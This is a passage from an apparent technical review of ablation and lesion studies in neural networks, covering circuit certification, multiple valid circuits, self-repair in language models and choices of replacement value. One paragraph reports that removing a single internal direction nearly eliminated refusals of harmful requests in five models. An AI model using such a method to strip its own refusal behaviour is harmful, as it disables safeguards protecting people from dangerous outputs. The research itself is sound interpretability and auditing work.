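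He and colleagues then audited seven models trained to follow instructions, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads that seemed to suffice and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before the real test, they registered their claims and predicted how many interventions each would take.

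They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, and for 89 per cent of these the number of interventions needed was within the predicted range. The three failures were all in the smallest model at a threshold of 98 per cent. The best sets there succeeded about 98.04 to 98.10 per cent of the time, so the claims were probably true but too close to the threshold to certify with 200,000 interventions.

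Because He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot had already supported, 220 out of 223 is not an estimate of the share of circuit claims that are true. The result is better evidence that their method lets investigators predict how much work a claim will take to test and keeps the risk of error at a known level.

Finding a set of heads that suffices for a task puts an upper limit on how many are needed, and ruling out every smaller set shows that the limit is exact. For one model, ruling them out took more than 330,000 interventions. The upper and lower limits met in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In the Qwen2.5 family, recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in those with 0.5 and 3 billion, though all three models are right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The number of heads needed evidently does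 not consistently rise or fall with the size of the model.

These certificates concern what carries the answer at the last word and do not predict the effect of removing heads. The swap leaves the model's computations at earlier words unchanged, so a head outside the certified set may have computed something essential there. Removing a head inside the set may do little harm if other heads compensate.

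### Many circuits in one network

Besides the differences between networks, several explanations may fit a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues took every possible circuit in this network, removed all the neurons and connections outside it, and tested whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Each is also what remains after a multiple lesion that leaves the behaviour intact.

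They then tried to work out what the neurons in each circuit do by assigning each neuron a logic gate (such as "and" or "or") that fit its activity. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, and there were more than 45,000 across all the circuits.

Starting from the algorithm did not identify a single explanation. XOR can be built in many ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for their intermediate steps in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so a researcher who had thought of only one of the two would have found perfect evidence for it.

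The count of 85 may overstate the network's ambiguity, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. But keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues searched only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

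This ambiguity could in principle explain the differences that He and colleagues found. If each language model had many sufficient sets of heads, two identical models might seem to differ because the search had picked a different set in each. He and colleagues rule this out for the Stanford models, because in each one exactly one pair of heads out of 10,296 passes the threshold of 0.9. Their result is compatible with that of Méloux and colleagues, because identifying the two heads that carry the answer does not establish how they compute it. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at one position, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that reproduces the behaviour and every consistent account of what its parts compute.

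Repeating a search on one model shows whether the method is stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent whether something is alive. Three searches with different seeds and examples found circuits that shared 86 to 100 per cent of their connections on average. The seeds seem to have varied the search and not the model's training, so the overlap is not evidence about differences between trained networks. It is also only weak evidence that the circuit is unique, because a method could return the same circuit every time even if many others were valid.

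An ablation test in the same paper is more informative. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections in GPT-2 reduced accuracy to 0.019, while removing any of 100 other sets of 20 lower-ranked connections left it at 0.932 or higher. If a separate circuit had been able to do the task alone, accuracy should have stayed high after the first ablation.

### One task, several mechanisms

A single network may also handle different examples of the same task in different ways. Circuit searches usually score each connection on many examples, average the scores and keep the highest-ranked connections. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out that this procedure returns one circuit whether or not the examples share a mechanism.

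To show the danger, they deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the full model when everything outside it is ablated, and 0 if it does no better than a model with the circuit ablated too. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

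| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. The mixed examples still produced one circuit that was faithful to both. Of its connections, 98 per cent were in at least one of the single-task circuits, which suggests that it was largely the two circuits combined. Someone who had seen only its high scores could easily have described it as a single mechanism.

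Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

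The 86 one-way transfers are hard to interpret because the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may partly overlap. Each circuit also contained only the top 5 per cent of connections, so a circuit found on easy examples may have left out connections that harder examples need. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. Surface changes did not always produce a difference, since all nine pairs in the task of continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions.

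Average deficits can be misleading when a network uses different mechanisms for different examples. Suppose a network uses unit A for half the examples and unit B for the other half. Removing A then halves the average score, which looks as if A made a moderate contribution to every example. Averaging over patients who use different regions for the same ability is misleading in the same way. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them before searching for circuits, though they treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that need further testing.

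### Prediction and control without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and lets us change it, even if a rival explanation works equally well.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit for an unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user, and uses it to compute a direction of activity that reduces the behaviour. On the model Gemma-2-2B, two searches with different samples of examples found circuits that only partly agreed. For flattery, 58 per cent of the connections found by either search were found by both. But the resulting directions were almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is identical), and so was the reduction in flattery. A plausible explanation is that the direction is an average over many features of the circuit,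 so it hardly matters which connections the search includes. This explanation does not require a unique circuit, though the comparison used only two samples.

The claim that some set of two heads suffices remains true however many other sets also suffice. He and colleagues established a claim of this kind about refusal, the tendency of instruction-trained models to turn down harmful requests. In five models, removing one direction from the model's internal activity cut refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Adding such a direction made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. A safety auditor can use this result without knowing whether another direction would have the same effect.

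The pragmatic reply is less convincing when someone uses an explanation to predict the effect of a new kind of intervention. Two circuits in the XOR network can reproduce its behaviour equally well and still suggest different answers about which connections it could lose. An investigator who wants to predict the effect of damage needs an explanation that has been tested by damaging the network. A way of controlling one network also may not work in another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied directions that steer one network to others trained from different seeds. Some worked, some worked partly, and some pushed the behaviour the wrong way.

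### What recurs from one seed to the next

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two possible answers to the older question of whether trained networks converge on the same mechanisms. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily.

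Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on problems from group theory. In one problem, the network is given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and must identify the single reordering that has the same effect as performing both in succession. They concluded that all their networks used the same algorithm, which turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer from the product. The algorithm can use any of several families of matrices, called representations. Across 50 random seeds, networks most often learned two representations, typically the ones named "sign" and "standard", but some learned others or more than two. They took the shared algorithm as evidence for weak universality and the variation in representations as evidence against strong universality.

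A lesion's effect depends on which representation the network uses. In the most closely studied network, the error was close to zero. Removing the activity that held the product of the "standard" matrices raised it to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the corresponding "sign" activity raised it only to 0.0009. A network that had never learned the standard representation would have no "standard" activity to remove.

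Language models show a similar mix of regularity and variation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests asking whether a mechanism recurs in its function, its position, when it develops in training, its relation to other components, or its geometric form. He studied attention heads that attend to the preceding word or word fragment, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. These heads emerged in every model at about the same point, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads directed their attention, so his results don't show that removing them would have the same effect in every model.

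In He and colleagues' data, the sufficient pair in all five Stanford models consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10 (counting from 0). The head numbers within those layers differ, but this means little because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are in layers 7 and 8 and belong to a group that earlier researchers had identified as steering the model away from the repeated name. Five models are not many, and heads that affect the answer at the last word probably tend to be in later layers anyway. Still, an investigator who had found the pair in one Stanford model would have known roughly where to look in the others.

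Larger patterns may recur even more reliably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how strongly the attention heads of a small model respond to different pieces of text, and the maps from four seeds have very similar overall shapes. The maps also differ in ways the researchers could not explain, because they examined only one seed closely.

McCann offers one reason why networks can share so much and still look different unit by unit. He trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to track nested brackets, and also studied nine seeds of Pythia-70m. A tool that breaks one network's activity into features failed badly on another's, but after a single rotation of the second network's activity, it worked almost as well as it had on the first. The networks had apparently learned similar features but spread them differently over their units. Braun and colleagues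 had derived this same freedom for linear networks.

McCann also tested whether lesions in one network predict lesions in another. For the bracket task, he used one network to estimate how much performance would drop when a component's output was replaced with its average, then compared this with the measured effect in the other networks after aligning them. Predicted and measured effects correlated at between 0.52 and 0.69, so one network's results accounted for between about a quarter and a half of the variation in another's. Lesioning one network was therefore no substitute for lesioning another, even though they had the same architecture, the same task and nearly perfect accuracy. The correlations are imprecise because each network has only ten components, and the study is a single-author preprint.

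## Compensation after ablation in language models

Even within a single network, an ablation can be a poor guide to what the removed unit was doing. In a language model, later units often change their output when an earlier one is removed, which partly compensates for its absence. Researchers call this self-repair, although the weights stay fixed and the change happens within a single pass through the model.

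### A shared running sum

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Both read the list and add their output to it. After the last layer, the list holds

final sum = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

The embedding represents the word itself, aₗ is what the attention heads of layer l add, and mₗ is what that layer's MLP adds. The model rescales this sum and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next word.

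Each unit therefore has a direct path to the output and many indirect paths through later layers. Removing a layer leaves everything that earlier layers wrote in the sum, whereas in the chain circuit it would cut the signal. Later layers read a sum that lacks the removed layer's contribution, so their output may change. Transformers share this topology, so the weights determine whether a later unit adds more, adds less or does nothing.

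### Direct effect and total effect

A unit's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score. An ablation measures the unit's total effect, which also includes the responses of all later units. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score, and removing it raises a later unit's contribution from 0 to 2. The score then falls by 1 instead of 3, and the difference of 2 is the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this as

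self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

which here is −1 − (−3) = 2. But a very different wiring gives the same result:

| Network | Head | Later unit | Answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Takeover, head removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Released brake, intact | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Released brake, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the head is ablated, the later unit in the first network replaces most of what the head did. In the second network, the later unit had been cancelling most of the head's output and stops once the head is ablated. Both networks have a direct effect of 3, a total loss of 1 and self-repair of 2, but the score falls from 3 to 2 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second. High self-repair is therefore not evidence that a network has another way to produce the answer.

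### From backup heads to noisy repair

The first three studies of self-repair date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, where it has to supply "Mary" and not "John". They found three "name mover" heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They measured the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

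Removing all the name movers at once lowered the difference by only 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues then searched the damaged model for heads that now influenced the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads already closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

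McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this idea on a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. The model had to complete 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one whole attention layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation.

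The model still compensated when an attention layer was removed. A later attention layer often added more to the answer's score, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also contributed, by lowering the top answer's score less than they did in the intact model. Both wirings in the table thus seem to occur in one model. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may have played a part in GPT-2.

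Both studies used narrow tasks, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models while the models read ordinary text, usually a million tokens (words or word fragments). They also used resample ablation, and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens, from almost no compensation to overcompensation, in which removing a useful head raised the right answer's score. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was almost unrelated to the loss from removing the head. An average repair of 70 per cent, like that in the Chinchilla model, can therefore include prompts with no repair at all.

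### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or neuron can respond. The cause is the final normalisation step, which divides the running sum by a number S that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. If no other unit responds, the answer's score changes by

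(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2 per cent rescaling makes up for more than half of the lost direct effect because it applies to the whole score, of which the head supplied only a small part.

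Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes about 30 per cent, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. They first describe it as a share of the head's direct effect and later as an upper limit on normalisation's share of self-repair, which are different quantities. Normalisation multiplies every word's score by the same positive factor, so it can raise the probability of the model's first choice but cannot restore an answer that has fallen to second place.

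Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that lower the right answer's score in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's lost direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out, so anti-erasure by a few neurons is only part of the explanation.

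### What the backup heads contribute

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the backup heads in GPT-2 small more closely. Removing the three name movers lowered the difference between the two names' scores by 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups were already contributing to the right answer before the removal, and their direct contribution nearly tripled after it, from 0.57 to 1.68.

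Gong and colleagues tested whether this response preserved the behaviour by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they instead held eight heads chosen by their own method, which suggests that the original list of backups is incomplete. The backups retained about 80 per cent of their growth when the normalisation factors were kept fixed, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

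Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing a candidate head both in the intact model and after removing the name movers, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in the intact model, as B does in the backup circuit when an investigator removes only B.

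The compensation depended on which heads were missing. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the ranking did no better than chance. Their wider tests gave weaker evidence. In eleven of twelve tests on several mechanisms, the growth in a head's effect agreed with its measured contribution to repair, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. In a separate experiment on eight other models, adding the heads their method chose completed a circuit better than adding random heads in all eight, but better than adding more closely matched heads in only five.

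Some mechanisms may have no comparable backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports removing the circuit for animacy from each of four models and then searching for another. The best remaining circuits scored close to zero on the researchers' measure. This does not rule out a backup spread over many connections, but it shows that not every behaviour has a compact one.

### Brakes that are always on

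Two other recent studies suggest that much self-repair is a by-product of how intact models work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running sum. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 unrelated ones. This pattern was missing early in training and developed gradually, so the models had learned it.

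Patrawala and colleagues then varied the previous layer's output between zero and double its normal strength. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that strength. When the output was zero, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like compensation. But they measured the direction of the layers' outputs, not task performance, so they cannot say how much behaviour this preserves. The pattern also cannot explain every case of compensation, because it is absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads.

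Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has one explanation, a "counterweight" that is already active before any ablation. They asked instruction-trained Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with seven to nine billion parameters to judge factual statements true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for more than half of the verdict.

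Instead of deleting the core, Ahmad and colleagues moved its activity gradually towards its value on the partner statement. They called the remaining signal the dose, λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 at the partner's value. They then measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict at each dose and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

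"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well.

If removing the head in the earlier table corresponds to a dose of 0, the takeover and the released brake both have a slope of γ = −2, because self-repair is the same in both. They differ in own, which is 2 for the takeover and 0 for the released brake. This value shows whether the later unit can support the answer without the head. Ahmad and colleagues found negative slopes for seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small and described the backups as a release of something already active. A negative slope alone does not show that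 the heads had been opposing the answer, and Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the documented backups, taken together, had been supporting it.

The straight lines favour a graded response over one that switches on when the core fails. But each line is an average over several hundred pairs of statements, and it could be nearly straight even if every pair switched abruptly at its own dose. The study also covers only one task, and 13 of the 81 units did not pass the test.

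How much a later unit helped varied widely between models. This table shows the margin in favour of the right verdict on true statements after Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core completely, and then after they also replaced the activity of one prominent counterweight with its activity on the partner statement:

| Model | Core swapped | Core and counterweight swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.55 | 1.08 |
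| Llama | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Qwen | 1.12 | 1.50 |

After ablation, the component that had opposed the right answer contributed nearly a third of the remaining margin in Gemma. It made almost no difference in Llama, and in Qwen it still opposed the right answer.

The wiring partly predicted these responses. For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes matches the direction the unit reads. This measure uses only the weights, and its rank correlation with the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82. It doesn't show whether the unit will compensate or add to the loss, because it ignores the sign of γ. Kaiser's comparison of connections in the cat brain had a similar limit.

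### Which explanation fits

The idea that some components exist only as spares has the least support. The Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, and the best-known backups were already active before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda saw these backups copy names in other kinds of text. McGrath and colleagues suggest a version of the idea in which training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favors networks that can cope with the loss, but they call it conjecture.

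Normalisation causes some self-repair, but clearly not all of it. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because a deletion usually shrinks the running sum, whereas swapping the core replaces the old signal with a new one and may not shrink it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their figure doesn't apply to deletions.

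A third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the running sum holds a draft answer, which each layer tends to improve. If an early head is ablated, a later head with the same ability can make the missing improvement. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as support for this view. However, explanations based on brakes and normalisation also predict self-repair, so it is weak support on its own.

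Rushing and Nanda have more specific evidence for refinement. When they gave GPT-2 small's backup heads the running sum that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. In GPT-2 medium, they added a head's own output to its input, and the head then contributed less, as if its work were already done. However, they had the impression that models do not compensate for the loss of heads responsible for basic operations, such as attending to the previous word. Refinement may therefore describe only some tasks.

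The refinement and counterweight explanations are also similar. A layer that corrects a draft in proportion to its error will oppose an earlier layer more when that layer writes too much and less when it writes too little, which produces a negative slope. Neither explanation requires the model to detect damage. So far, the evidence fits a mixture of graded responses and rescaling better than any single mechanism. None of these studies measured self-repair in the largest current models.

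### Frozen weights and relearning

Because the weights are frozen during an ablation, the wiring that produces the compensation must have existed before it. Restoring the head restores the original output exactly. After a brain injury, by contrast, relearning and reorganisation soon mix with these immediate changes.

Researchers can train a language model further as a step separate from ablation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, with further training on the indirect-object task, self-repair of head 9.9, one of Wang and colleagues' name movers, increased roughly in line with training time until it changed abruptly. Training can therefore change how well a network withstands a later ablation. But the head was present during this training, so the experiment does not show recovery from damage.

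### What a small ablation effect shows

If removing a head barely changes the answer, the model can do without that head on those prompts, with that replacement value and with every other unit in place. This is useful to someone who wants to make the model smaller, but it is weak evidence about what the head was doing. In the first study, the name movers wrote the right name to the output, yet removing all three caused a drop of only 5 per cent.

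A small effect from ablation is also weak evidence that the behaviour is robust. In GPT-2 small, removing the name mover heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. And if the effect is small because another component now suppresses the behaviour less, there may be no second route that produces it.

Rushing and Nanda think that ablation can still find the most important parts of a circuit. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few units matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when the model compensates for part of their loss. Units near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, especially if the model compensates for some of them more than for others. Measuring the direct effect as well would reveal a head whose large contribution the ablation had hidden, but not a dormant backup, which has neither a direct effect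 nor an ablation effect until another unit is removed.

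## How to ablate an artificial network and what to report

An investigator will usually miss a dormant backup unless the experiment is designed to find one. The same is true of most of the other wirings that mislead lesion studies, because every choice in an ablation makes the result sensitive to some features of the wiring and insensitive to others. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices:

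- what counts as a unit
- whether to ablate units, connections or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- at which positions in the text to do so
- whether to destroy a signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the suspected circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies of language models, and no two had made the same six choices.

### What to put in the unit's place

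The units that read an ablated unit's output still need a number to work with. The common replacement values answer different questions:

| Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | Does the network still work if this unit is silent? |
| The unit's average on the task | Does the network need whatever this unit varies with the input? |
| Its activity on another input | Does the network still work if this unit has a normal value that belongs to a different input? |
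| The constant that does the least harm | How well can the network do with no information from this unit? |

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give opposite results for the same unit, as they do for unit A of the disinhibition circuit. A is always on and keeps B from blocking the output, so zero ablation abolishes the behaviour and the investigator finds A essential. Mean ablation replaces A's output of 1 with its average, which is also 1, so nothing changes and the investigator finds A irrelevant. Both findings are correct, because the circuit needs A's signal but the signal carries no information about the input.

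This table gives the accuracy of all five circuits after an ablation of A, when x is 0 half the time and 1 half the time:

| Circuit | Zero | Value from a random input | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Parallel | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Duplicate | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Backup | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Disinhibition | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The parallel circuit works without A, but giving A its value from another input can make the output wrong. This happens when x is 0 and the other input is 1, because A then comes on. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this spoofing and distinguishes it from deletion, which is the loss of information that the network needs. A replacement value can spoof the network by making one input look like another, or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zero can also spoof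 the network, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that it is sometimes so unusual that it acts as a strong signal itself. An average can be unusual too, since a unit that is on for half of all inputs averages 0.5, a value that no unit in these five circuits ever takes.

To separate deletion from spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant that changes the model's output least:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

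Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is its output when the unit is fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over the task's inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant, because the average loss of a random replacement is a weighted average of the losses from constant replacements.

Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss from substituting the best constant was 11 per cent of the loss from substituting zero, 18 per cent of that from a value taken from another input, and 33 per cent of that from the average. By their reasoning, most of the damage that the older methods measured was spoofing.

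The best constant is useful for testing whether a network needs a unit's information, but not for predicting what happens if the unit fails. In the disinhibition circuit, for example, it would make A look harmless. It also gives the investigator something extra to fit. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside a circuit of 1,000 connections, the loss was 62 per cent lower with optimised constants than with averages. Part of this improvement could come from the constants themselves, since Li and Janson trained them to reduce the loss. The best constant for a unit can also change when other units are missing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a version that takes less computation because it computes one constant for each unit in advance and uses it throughout the search for a circuit.

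Miller and colleagues found a counterpart of unit A in a small transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections supplies only information about position, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not when its value is replaced with one from another input, which leaves the information intact.

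An earlier study tested three automatic search methods on this model, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. The searches replaced activations with values from other inputs, but the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redrew the list to match the type of ablation the searches used and applied all three methods to connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

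The same choice arises in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to study only how the model picks the right name.

If the research question doesn't determine which value should replace a component's output, an investigator can try several. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested three on a model that had learned from examples to give sums one too high. Ablating certain attention heads returned the model to ordinary addition whether the replacement was zero, the average or a value chosen for each example, so the result is unlikely to come from one odd replacement value.

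### The form of the damage

An investigator can also damage a unit without silencing it. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, surveyed models of brain-damaged patients and found five methods: cutting connections, adding noise to their strengths, removing units, adding noise to the units' activity, and weakening all connections by the same factor. Most modellers had used one method and assumed the others would give the same result.

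Guest and colleagues tested this assumption on two models. The first names animals and artefacts. Its creators had reported that cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the connection strengths impaired the naming of animals more. They had linked the two forms of damage to two different diseases. Guest and colleagues reproduced the difference between the two forms of damage with one set of training items but not with another, where cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more than that of animals. The outcome depended on how many features the items in each category had and which features occurred together.

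In the second model, which carries out everyday sequences of actions, every form of damage except weakening all the connections had much the same effect. The form of damage can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and it is difficult to tell which without trying more than one.

Guest and colleagues also mention that modellers normally exempt bias units from damage, which affects what a lesion can reveal. Units in such models usually receive input from a bias unit, which is always active and sets how easily they switch on. Unit A in the disinhibition circuit does the same job. If the designer had drawn A as a bias unit, modellers following this convention would not have lesioned it or called it essential.

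Injured neurons often keep working, but badly, instead of falling silent. In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) simulated the sense of smell of the moth *Manduca sexta* and injured neurons by making their axons lose some spikes. They found that deleting neurons had different downstream effects than this more realistic injury, and concluded that ablation may be a poor substitute for natural injury in some nervous systems.

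Their model also shows one way that wiring can reduce the effect of a diffuse injury. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons run side by side from one brain region to the next. An injury that weakens both reduces the inhibition as well as the signal, so the losses partly cancel. Retraining could fully restore the output after injuries of up to about 8 per cent when there were no inhibitory neurons, and up to about 30 per cent when there were seven for every five excitatory ones. An investigator who deleted only excitatory neurons would miss this protection.

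The right way to damage an artificial network depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to shrink a model should delete units, but someone worried about imprecise hardware should add noise to the weights.

### Units or connections

Removing a unit changes the input of every unit it connects to. Cutting one connection changes the input of only one of them, but can do more damage than removing the whole unit. In the backup circuit, removing A allows B to switch on and take over. Cutting only the connection from A to C leaves B switched off, so C receives nothing and the behaviour fails. In the duplicate circuit, the same cut does no harm, because B is already sending C the signal.

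This single cut distinguishes the two circuits, which no removal of units can do. Similarly, cutting the loop on node 0 of the Space Invaders network did more damage than removing the whole node.

Miller and colleagues examined how the choice of ablation method affects the score of the published circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. The original researchers had replaced the output of every unit outside the circuit with an average, and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated connections instead of units. They got lower scores when they used values from other inputs instead of an average, or ablated at every position in the text instead of only those the circuit specifies. Scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent, depending on the combination of choices.

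They recommend testing a circuit in the terms its discoverers use to describe it, so a claim about connections should be tested by ablating connections. But by that rule, the best match for the published circuit was one of the versions with a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the isolated circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the isolated circuit does so by 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

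### One at a time or in groups

For two units, four measurements show whether the effect of losing one depends on the other:

interaction = v(all) − v(without A) − v(without B) + v(without both)

This measure equals the loss from removing A, plus the loss from removing B, minus the loss from removing both. Unlike Kaufman and colleagues' measure, it does not average over the states of the other units.

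| Circuit | All | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Parallel, C intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parallel, C already removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Duplicate or backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Disinhibition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

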